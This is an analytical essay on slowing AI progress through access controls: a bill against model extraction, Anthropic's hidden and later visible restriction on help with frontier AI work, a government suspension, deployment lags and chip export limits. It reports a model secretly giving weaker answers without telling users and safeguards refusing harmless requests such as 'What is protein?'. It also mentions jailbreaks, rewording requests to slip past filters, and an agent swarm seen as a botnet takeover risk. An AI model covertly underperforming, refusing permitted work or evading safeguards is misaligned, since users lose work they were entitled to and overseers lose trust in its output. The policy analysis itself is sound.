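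The bill targets "model extraction attacks". LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283* defines these as querying a closed American model to replicate it or train a competitor while evading the owner's access controls. Federal agencies would have to identify the foreign entities responsible, and the Commerce Department would share threat information with the companies that own the models, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Offenders' names would go on a public list, and the first could appear within 210 days of the law taking effect. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes two possible penalties in a draft: placement on the Commerce Department's export blacklist, known as the Entity List, and sanctions under a 1977 law on presidential emergency powers.

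Supporters see the bill as a complement to chip limits. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says the bill would close a loophole that lets China distill American models instead of training its own. That overstates what distillation can do, although distillation does let a lab that is short of chips benefit from another company's chips. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, adds that copied capabilities could serve a rival's military and that copies may lack the original's safety guardrails. It doubts that existing computer fraud and trade secret laws can deal with industrial-scale, state-backed copying.

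The same think tank wants changes to the bill so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research or slow American innovation. Distillation is an ordinary technique, and CNAS (2026), another think tank, notes that OpenAI offers customers tools for it. The bill's focus on evading access controls helps separate copying from normal use, but the boundary could still be unclear for researchers. Javaheri's group, at Oxford and Tübingen, for example, had to train student models on the outputs of closed models to test the defences. The bill targets foreign adversaries, so it is unlikely to be used against such a group, but a vague definition could still make universities cautious.

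Sanctions also require the government to know who did the copying. OpenAI blames people working on Moonshot's behalf for a "core cluster" of the July activity, but CyberScoop found no technical evidence for this in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI said it was withholding further information for security reasons, which may be sensible for a company protecting its systems. But a government that blacklisted a firm on the same basis would be asking other countries to trust a competitor's accusation without seeing technical evidence.

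The penalties might not change much for a lab that already has trouble buying American chips and can't legally buy Claude. They would probably matter more to a company like Alibaba, which has customers and suppliers abroad. In either case, a sanction would come months after the copying, and the lab would keep the data.

### Followers and the frontier

How long API controls would delay a follower depends on how much distillation reduces the compute it needs and how quickly the compute needed to catch up falls anyway. Suppose distillation cuts the compute needed to reach some level to a quarter, in line with Epoch AI's rough finding of a several-fold gain. If the compute needed falls 16× a year, a lab that lost the whole gain would have to wait another six months to reach the same level with the same chips (log 4 / log 16 = 0.5 years). At 3× a year, the wait would be about 15 months. If the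 defences only reduced the gain from fourfold to twofold, the delays would be about 3 and 8 months.

These are illustrations, and the real effect could fall outside them. The 16× rate comes from a period when followers could distill, so catch-up might be slower without distillation. But labs could shorten the delay by hiring experts, learning from open-weight models and reusing old data. Labs with little compute would be hurt most because they are least able to run the extra RL that makes up for missing traces. A large company with its own data and chips might barely be affected.

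API controls against copying should have almost no direct effect on the frontier, because OpenAI and Anthropic can still read their own models' full traces, including anything they hide from customers, and train successors on them. The main downsides for the two companies are engineering time and some lost business.

Strong API defences may also affect what happens if a leading lab decides to slow down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that a slower American frontier would also slow China. Strong defences would weaken that argument, because a rival that can't learn from the leader's outputs isn't held back when they stop improving. But the rival would also start from further behind, so the leader could slow down for longer before being overtaken.

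## Refusing customers, regions and uses

A developer can also refuse customers for reasons unrelated to copying. The task may be dangerous, or the customer may be a competitor or live in a country the developer won't serve. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes this kind of selective refusal as an alternative to publishing AI systems openly. The aim is to keep a system's safe capabilities available while preventing its dangerous ones from spreading. To do this, the developer has to restrict what users can do with the system and stop them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to get around the restrictions. Both are easier with a cloud service than with software that runs on the user's own hardware.

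Shevlane was concerned about users gaining access to dangerous capabilities. In June 2026, Anthropic used the same approach to avoid speeding up other AI developers.

### The Claude Fable 5 restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The model has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but Anthropic added classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead, and the user sees a notice. On page 13 of a 319-page system card, Anthropic disclosed that it would also deliberately give weaker help with requests "targeting frontier LLM development", without telling the user. Its examples were building pretraining pipelines, building infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing AI chips.

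Willison (2026) quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. It lists three methods under which Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Prompt modification changes the request before the model reads it. Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the network's internal values to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights to change how the model responds.

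According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic restricted this work because it feared helping other developers build systems as risky as its own, possibly without comparable safeguards. It was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, but contract terms mainly restrain companies that intend to follow them, so Anthropic also wanted a technical barrier.

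Anthropic had a separate reason for the secrecy, which it explained only after the protests, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, for instance by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so it has to be robust and takes longer to build. An invisible safeguard can be narrower and still work, with few false positives. But it also leaves an honest researcher who gets poor code unable to tell whether the task was hard or Anthropic was holding the model back, and so unable to report a safeguard applied by mistake. The argument is also too broad, since it would apply equally to hacking and biological weapons, where Anthropic chose visible safeguards.

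Objections began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that both open-source researchers and safety experts who usually side with Anthropic criticised the policy. Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy would help people who argue that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour.

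Late on 10 June, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. In its apps, Opus 4.8 now answers flagged requests and the user sees a notice. In the API, Anthropic blocks flagged requests and gives a reason, and developers can choose to have another model answer automatically.

The change addressed Lambert's complaint better than Ball's, because Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Safety and commercial interest both favour refusing to help competitors, so outsiders can't easily tell which matters more. Anthropic describes its classifiers as detecting a kind of work, so a careful university group and a reckless competitor would get the same refusal for the same request. If weak safeguards at other labs are the real concern, a system based partly on who is asking would address it better.

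### Who was affected

Anthropic estimated that the original, invisible version would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This could still be a large share of those organisations' work. If they each sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would be affected (0.03 / 0.1). If they sent ten times the average, which is plausible for AI developers, the share would be about 3%.

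There is little evidence about actual cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis saw Fable 5 degrade the firm's work on running models efficiently on GPUs. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which develops open models, felt that Anthropic was telling the public it trusted nobody else to do AI research. SemiAnalysis may well have been right about the cause, but when a safeguard is invisible, even an expert can't easily tell sabotage from an ordinary bad answer.

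The 0.03% figure also describes a safeguard that lasted about two days. Anthropic warned that the visible version might produce more false positives, but by September it considered the problem smaller. An Anthropic help page lists frontier model development, along with biology and distillation, among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, and gives this as a reason for charging customers for requests it blocks before any output.

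According to the same help page, the restriction was still in force in September, when Fable 5.1 came out. It probably applies to Fable 5.2 too, though this is less certain. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's strong safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology, without mentioning AI development, but the launch announcement for Fable 5 didn't list the restriction either.

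Development inside Anthropic clearly continued. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after twelve weeks, and Fable 5.2 came ten weeks later. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's knowledge extends to June 2026, so some of its training must have happened around the time of the dispute or later. Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 on most tests and did at least as well on agentic coding at roughly half the cost per task.

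The effect on followers is harder to judge. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to speed up model development with Fable. Zhipu's cybersecurity project partly supports his view. Its researchers gave up on Fable because of the safeguards, but they continued with other American models.

### Cutting off rivals and countries

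Anthropic had refused whole companies before. In June 2025 it cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a coding tool, and Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained access under a different owner. Wired reported that Anthropic also revoked OpenAI's own API access around the start of August 2025, except for benchmarking and safety tests.

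OpenAI launched GPT-5 about a week later. The model must have been nearly finished by then, so the launch shows only that losing Claude didn't seriously disrupt it. OpenAI also stayed at the frontier over the following year, as one would expect of a lab with strong coding models of its own. Windsurf was in a weaker position because many of its customers came for Claude. A cut-off threatens the product of any company that sells access to other developers' models.

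OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China. Without an ownership rule, a Chinese lab could buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore.

Chinese labs progressed quickly under these bans. DeepSeek released R1 about six months after OpenAI's block, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared ten months after Anthropic's ownership rule. But the bans didn't cut off the labs' access to American models, so this progress isn't good evidence that they didn't need those models. Anthropic says that Moonshot and other Chinese labs kept using Claude through fraudulent accounts. The Next Web, citing the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports that resellers on Taobao and Telegram sell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the list price. These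 cases show that bans don't stop followers who can evade them, but they are much weaker evidence of what an effective ban would do.

### The government's suspension order

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government imposed a much stricter restriction. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control directive required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. It therefore switched both models off for every customer, while its other models stayed available.

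Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It said officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow one, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. If so, the order took very little capability away from attackers, who could use another model. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the letter didn't give details of the government's concern.

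The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that recalling models over any narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because perfect resistance to jailbreaks doesn't seem possible yet.

The government first let trusted American organisations use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered officials expanded early access. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider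 whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks would have let Anthropic keep serving American customers, but every customer would have had to prove their nationality.

The eighteen-day suspension had no visible effect on the main followers. Moonshot launched K3 on 15 July, two weeks after Fable's return, and Fable had been available for only three days before the suspension. Anthropic had released Opus 5 by early August. A suspension this short could hardly have changed either company's progress much, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how far it disrupted the work of the company's foreign staff.

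### Vetted users first

A developer can also release a model in stages. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders of critical software. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that there were about 150 of these organisations, and ITPro names Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco among them. The programme aimed to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a model as good at finding them.

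A staged release can succeed without slowing AI progress, as long as it lasts until the repairs are done. The general public waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model, and then got one with its hacking skills blocked. Open-weight models might take longer to catch up. In October, Epoch AI estimated that they were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. Counted from April, that lag would have put an open model with Mythos Preview's hacking skills in October or November, too early for a fix that took a year.

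Anthropic has since added more levels of access. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. Large customers who can't use Mythos directly can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1. It scans their code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Claude Security is close to Shevlane's original idea, because the customer gets a useful result without unrestricted use of the capability behind it.

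The newest restriction applies to everyone outside Anthropic. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause may slow some followers, because they can't learn from the outputs of a model they can't use. Anthropic's own research doesn't depend on public release, and by November the company had an unreleased model that scored well above Fable 5.2. A long pause could still slow Anthropic by reducing the revenue that pays for its chips. But the company continues to sell Fable 5.2, and the pause is less than a week old, so there is no outcome to measure yet.

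### What a refused customer loses

A refused customer can use the next-best model available to it, so its loss is the difference between the two models. For a flagged request to Fable, the substitute might be a Claude Opus model or one from OpenAI or Google. If every leading lab refuses, the substitute is an open-weight model.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight substitute, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, which matters to customers who can't or won't use a Chinese model.

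A three-month lag means the best open model performs about as well now as the best public closed model did three months ago. Suppose the newest closed model lets a research team work 1.8 times as fast as it would without AI, and a model three months older lets it work 1.5 times as fast. A team that is refused the closed model and uses the open one instead would get 83% as much done (1.5/1.8), losing two months of progress a year. These speeds are illustrative, though 1.8 is close to what METR's figures imply for Anthropic. A lab with a strong model of its own would lose less.

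Refused customers who switch to open models stay a fixed time behind only while those models improve as fast as closed ones. If open models improved at 80% of the speed of closed models, a three-month lag would grow to 5.4 months after a year. Refusals could cause such a slowdown. Some open-weight developers train on the outputs of closed models, so cutting off those developers might also weaken the models that other refused customers depend on. A developer might also stop publishing its weights for commercial or legal reasons. Customers would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind every month.

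Raschka, too, compares open models with closed models that the public can use. If Anthropic and others stop releasing their best models, open models will appear to catch up, even if they are falling further behind the models inside the labs. A customer who is refused access would then be at less of a disadvantage to other customers, but at more of a disadvantage to the labs' own researchers.

An average over many benchmarks can also understate the loss for a particular task. The gap in cybersecurity was about twice Raschka's general figure. A customer who switches to an open-weight model must also own or rent suitable hardware, while a customer of a closed model pays only for use.

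### Costs to research and competition

The broad safeguards around Fable 5 blocked a lot of harmless work. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. A person who used Fable for twenty sessions a week could still have met a fallback about once a week.

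Biologists were among the worst affected. Within two months, in August, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

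Independent testing also suffered. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several organisations could not fully evaluate the model because a weaker one kept answering in its place. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the weaker model answered every time, so a score would have measured that model instead. Outsiders need such tests to check a developer's claims about capability and safety.

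The restriction on AI development is a particular problem for safety research, because much of it involves the same engineering. To test whether removing texts about weapons from the training data makes a model safer, a researcher has to build a pretraining pipeline, which Anthropic gives as an example of restricted work. Anthropic says the classifiers are narrow and shouldn't affect most AI research. Verified access could spare safety researchers the false positives, as it does for some biologists, but the verification programmes that Anthropic advertised with Mythos 5.2 cover only life sciences and cybersecurity.

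Restrictions like these also give the leading lab an advantage. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, would rather bar the top lab from using its own best model for frontier research. He objected that Anthropic had done the opposite by letting its own researchers use the full model while restricting others, which he said would keep the frontier advancing and increase the imbalance of power. Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, thought that concentrating these capabilities would slow science as a whole. Anthropic would reply that equal access also helps the least careful developers. While OpenAI and Google sell comparable models, the restriction can't protect much or concentrate much power, because anyone Anthropic refuses can go to them. If all three adopted the same rule, it would protect more but also concentrate more power.

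The effect of refusing access to a model depends on how much the model contributes to research. Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its senior researchers and had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Withholding such a model slows outsiders only slightly. Withholding a model that could do most of the research itself would be a far more effective control, and would give the lab that kept it a far bigger lead.

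## Delaying a lab's use of its own newest model

A lab that refuses outside customers can still use its newest model to develop the next one. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them to the public. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

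A rule that temporarily keeps a lab from using its newest model for AI research directly slows the lab that is advancing the frontier. The lab keeps its chips, staff and older models, and loses only the extra speed the newest model would have added. The effect therefore depends on how much better that model is at research than the previous one.

### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI's growing ability to build its successors could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the incident with the swarm of OpenAI's agents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn much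 about dangerous behaviour from today's models. Models in 2023 were too weak for that, so he thinks a slowdown then made little sense.

Amodei's November essay still rejects a pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. He wants a legal speed limit instead. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the proposal at length. The proposal treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. It runs from models writing code for filtering data, which they have done for years, to a model building its successor with no human intervention or understanding, which Amodei calls "full RSI" and considers dangerous. The law would draw a line between these ends by setting a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use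 a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026).

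The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights. No security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It has moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

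### What a 14-day wait costs

Suppose the old model lets a lab do research at twice the pace it would manage without AI, and the new model would raise that to three times. In a 14-day wait at 2×, the lab does 28 days' worth of unaided research. At 3×, the same work would have taken 28/3, or about 9.3 days. The wait therefore costs about 4.7 days:

time lost = wait × (1 − old pace / new pace) = 14 × (1 − 2/3) ≈ 4.7 days

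The table varies the length of the wait and the gain in speed.

| Pace with old model → new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× → 1.8× | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2× → 3× | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2× → 4× | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 2× → 10× | 11.2 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The top row is probably closest to the present, since METR put Anthropic's total acceleration, from AI and everything else, at about 2×. AI's share of that may be smaller than the 80% METR estimated. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a lab whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to expand its research compute to match. Counting that expansion separately cuts AI's share to under half. If this is right, a lab loses less by waiting for a better model, and limits on its research compute would slow it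 more.

The loss recurs with every new model. Häggström generously estimates the total at 6 × 14 = 84 days, assuming that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that Anthropic could no longer stop, and that all progress halts during each 14-day wait. But research would continue during the waits because the old model stays in use. At 4.7 days lost per generation, the six waits would delay progress by about 28 days, which strengthens his complaint about the size of the offer.

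The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a similar figure with a much more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

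These medians come from very wide distributions, and the assumptions favour the policy. The 14-day figures assume the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid automation. For the 60 to 90 days, Lifland assumes a start in January 2027 and a new wait for every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab that improved its models in many small steps might seldom have to wait.

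A short wait may have benefits besides delay. It gives staff two weeks to test a model before it starts writing the code that trains its successor, work in which a misaligned model could do lasting damage. Anthropic's wording also allows the new model to be used for safety research from the first day. Lifland sees some value in practising, since a lab that has tried a short wait should find a longer one easier.

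### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Amodei calls the training delay "very substantial" in such a close race. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this postponement.

The estimate is so low because it assumes that research and development continue while the training run is delayed. Staff keep looking for better methods, and the lab can keep improving its existing base models through reinforcement learning. If training efficiency improves 10× a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, six weeks of research raises it by about 30% (10^(6/52) ≈ 1.30). At 3× a year, the gain is about 14%. A run that starts in January should therefore produce a better model than the same run would have in November, and chips that would have been used for pretraining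 can run experiments in the meantime.

Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things. A company can lose customers if its product arrives six weeks late, even if the industry reaches some dangerous capability only a few days later than it would have. Moving more than 100 people could matter more than the date of the run because it takes labour away from capabilities research. But a lab whose models already do much of the coding may need those people less than it would have two years ago.

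### Lags of several months

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish two stricter versions of the wait. Under a deployment lag, a lab may do AI research only with models at least a certain number of months old, or with newer models that are no more capable than those. Under a freeze, it may never use a model above a fixed level of capability for this work, however old the model becomes. A lag moves forward with the frontier, while a freeze holds research further and further behind it.

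Lifland and colleagues suggested a lag of perhaps nine months. During a wait this long, unlike Anthropic's, several new models may appear before the first one becomes available for research. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every three months and each makes research 20% faster than the last. With a 14-day wait, the lab loses 2.3 days in each three-month cycle, or under 3% of its time. With a nine-month lag, it is always three models behind, so it works at 1/1.2³, or 58%, of the pace it could otherwise reach. If each model makes research 50% faster, the lab works at only 30% of that pace.

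A lag therefore slows research most when AI is speeding it up the most, which Lifland and colleagues count as an advantage. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development have less reason to oppose the rule, because they would expect it to slow research only a little. A long lag also delays when a model can sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. The public would probably also get a model before the lab used it to build the next one, the reverse of today's usual order, which would give society more time to react.

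A lag slows a lab less at the start, when old and new models differ less. elifland and romeo think limiting research compute would be about as good as a lag or slightly better. Ideally they would combine the two, because a compute limit slows a lab immediately and a lag has more long-term benefits. Nearly all of this modelling comes from people connected with the AI Futures Project, so these estimates don't independently confirm each other.

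### Howard's proposal

In June, during the dispute over Fable 5, Howard (2026) proposed what he called an easy way to slow recursive self-improvement. Under his proposal, the lab with the top-ranked model must not use it for work on frontier AI, and everyone else should have access to it. He concludes that the frontier then doesn't advance, "by definition", and that the arrangement avoids a dangerous imbalance of power.

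Barring the leading lab from using its best model would not necessarily stop the frontier from advancing. The lab could continue its research with its people, chips and previous model, and labs raised the frontier for years before any model could help much. The rule also lets rivals do research with a better model than the leader may use. Once a rival builds a stronger model, the frontier has advanced. The rule then applies to that rival, and the old leader gains access to the new best model.

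How much Howard's rules slow the frontier depends on how close the labs are. Suppose two equally matched labs can each work at 3× with the best model and at 2× with the next best. Without the rules, each uses its own best model and the frontier advances at 3×. With them, the leader slows to 2× while the follower works at 3× and catches up. They then keep trading places, so each spends about half its time at each speed, and the frontier advances at about 2.5×. Among three such labs, each leads only a third of the time, and the frontier advances at about 2.7×. The rules slow progress more when one lab is far ahead, because the frontier then advances at 2× until another lab catches up.

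Howard's rules would slow the frontier somewhat, by about a sixth in the two-lab example. They would stop it only if the leader couldn't progress with its older tools and every rival was too far behind to overtake it. The claim about power holds up better, because the leading lab could no longer turn a lead in models into a lead in research speed. Rivals could catch up more easily, but careless developers would also get the best model.

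Howard would rather open up recursive self-improvement and "democratize it as much as possible" than slow down. But he argued that a company that has the best model and says progress should slow ought to start by barring its own staff from using that model. This challenge to Anthropic applies even if the frontier keeps advancing. In November, Anthropic adopted his first rule for 14 days at a time, but went against his second by pausing general release of new frontier models.

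### What counts as capabilities research

How much a delay restricts a lab depends on how the forbidden work is defined. Anthropic's commitment defines it by purpose, covering research *aimed at* improving capabilities. If engineers use the new model to build a faster system for testing safety, and that system later speeds up reinforcement learning, the company has arguably kept its commitment. Dean and Larsen define the work by effect, counting any computing work that helps capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. They include experiments on algorithms and data, the generation or filtering of training data, and any internal use of models that supports these. This closes the loophole, but it would also keep a new model out of much safety research. They concede that the category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases.

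Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them or they made the rule too complicated. Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it was helping with AI research, which the group thinks is feasible with some practice.

A rule would also need to define when the delay starts. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but labs save copies of a model throughout training and may go on adjusting it for months. An unfinished copy could already be better at research than the previous model, and a lab could use it before the delay began unless the rule covered such copies.

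### What outsiders could check

The public can't tell whether Anthropic keeps its promise, because only the company knows when a model finished training and what staff then used it for. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

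An evaluator would need good records. For each internal use of a model, the logs that Dean and Larsen propose would list the model, the key's owner, the number of tokens used and any research jobs launched. They would also include the transcript unless privacy terms forbade it. With these logs, the evaluator could find every request to a model still in its waiting period and trace it to any resulting experiment. A supplement to the proposal discusses using the same system to verify deployment lags.

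Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a rule about which model a lab may use requires a full account of its chips, because the lab could otherwise run the forbidden model on unmonitored computers. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic system is robust enough against a company determined to cheat, but they think extra measures could hold the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure.

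An error of 6% may be tolerable for a limit on research compute, but it is more worrying for a delay on using the newest model, because a model can give valuable advice in very few tokens. A researcher could show the new model last week's results, ask which experiment to run next, and then have the old model write the code and launch the job. The forbidden question would use almost no compute, and the large amount recorded for the experiment would appear legitimate. Transcripts and whistleblowers would be more likely than a chip count to expose this.

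If the wait applies only to internal use, a lab could also get around it by buying training data that another company generated with the new model. Lifland and colleagues raise the same problem for their proposed limits on compute, and suggest that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. A uniform lag, which applies to customers as well, would prevent more of this, but auditors would then have to judge what millions of customers were doing.

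### What rivals do meanwhile

Anthropic's wait applies only to Anthropic. If its models define the frontier, the wait slows the frontier until another lab overtakes it. A 14-day wait that adds 4.7 days to each generation would hardly threaten a lead of a few months. A 90-day wait that adds 30 days to each generation would use up a three-month lead in three generations. After that, a rival that wasn't waiting would set the frontier's pace, and further restraint by Anthropic would have little direct effect on that pace.

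This is why Amodei wants the longer period in law, where it would bind OpenAI and Google too. Häggström rejects that condition, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows only from 90 km/h to 85, and he wants the company to stop on its own and raise awareness. Stopping would remove one of the leading labs from the race and might make governments act. If they didn't, the arithmetic above suggests that stopping would gain little more than the time Anthropic's rivals needed to catch up.

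Amodei argues that a lab should stay near the front because a successful, careful company makes rivals copy its safety practices, a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei partly concedes this, but says the effect is weaker for a company that isn't leading. If Mowshowitz is right, losing the lead through a long delay would do less harm than Amodei's strategy implies.

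An American law would not bind Chinese labs. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at about 4 to 8 months, but estimate that Chinese labs would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted, because they would have less to copy. A delay would slow American labs rather than halt them, so their lead should last longer than a year. It might even grow if they used the time to protect their weights, since China could steal the results of fast progress if security were weak. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States has room to slow down, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Delaying the use of new models would not reduce that advantage, provided the chips stayed where they were.

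## Limiting access to chips and cloud computing

Chips are easier to track than a model's weights. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them, and nobody can count the copies, whereas a factory has to make each chip and the chip's owner has to ship, house and power it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is an especially good point of control because it can be detected and measured, owners can keep others from using it, and very few companies can produce it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests measuring a cluster by its operations per second, its memory and the connections between its machines.

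A chip limit also covers more activities than a model limit. Training, experiments and teams of agents all use the same stock of chips, so a lab that is short of them has to do less of at least one. But a count of chips doesn't show whether they are used to train a frontier model or to answer customers' questions.

### Export limits

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In December 2025, President Trump relaxed them to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January, and officials now review each license application separately. Under the rule, sales of a chip to China can't exceed half of its sales in the United States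 or divert factory capacity from American customers.

The Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank, estimated that this rule could allow up to a million chips into China, with about four times the computing power of China's own chip output for the year. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that only about 40,000 H200s had arrived by November. A licence doesn't guarantee a sale, and China had restricted imports of an earlier Nvidia chip after Washington allowed its sale again.

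Other rules became stricter in 2026. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes May guidance confirming that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad need a licence too. Since 19 November, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's parent company is American. The same rule makes it harder for chip factories to assume that a Chinese customer's design is harmless. Within days, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese chip designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*).

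These limits seem to leave Chinese labs short of compute. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites estimates that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, and notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained publicly of limited access. In Leong (2026), *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, a journalist at The Information says DeepSeek and Moonshot have money for more compute than they can get.

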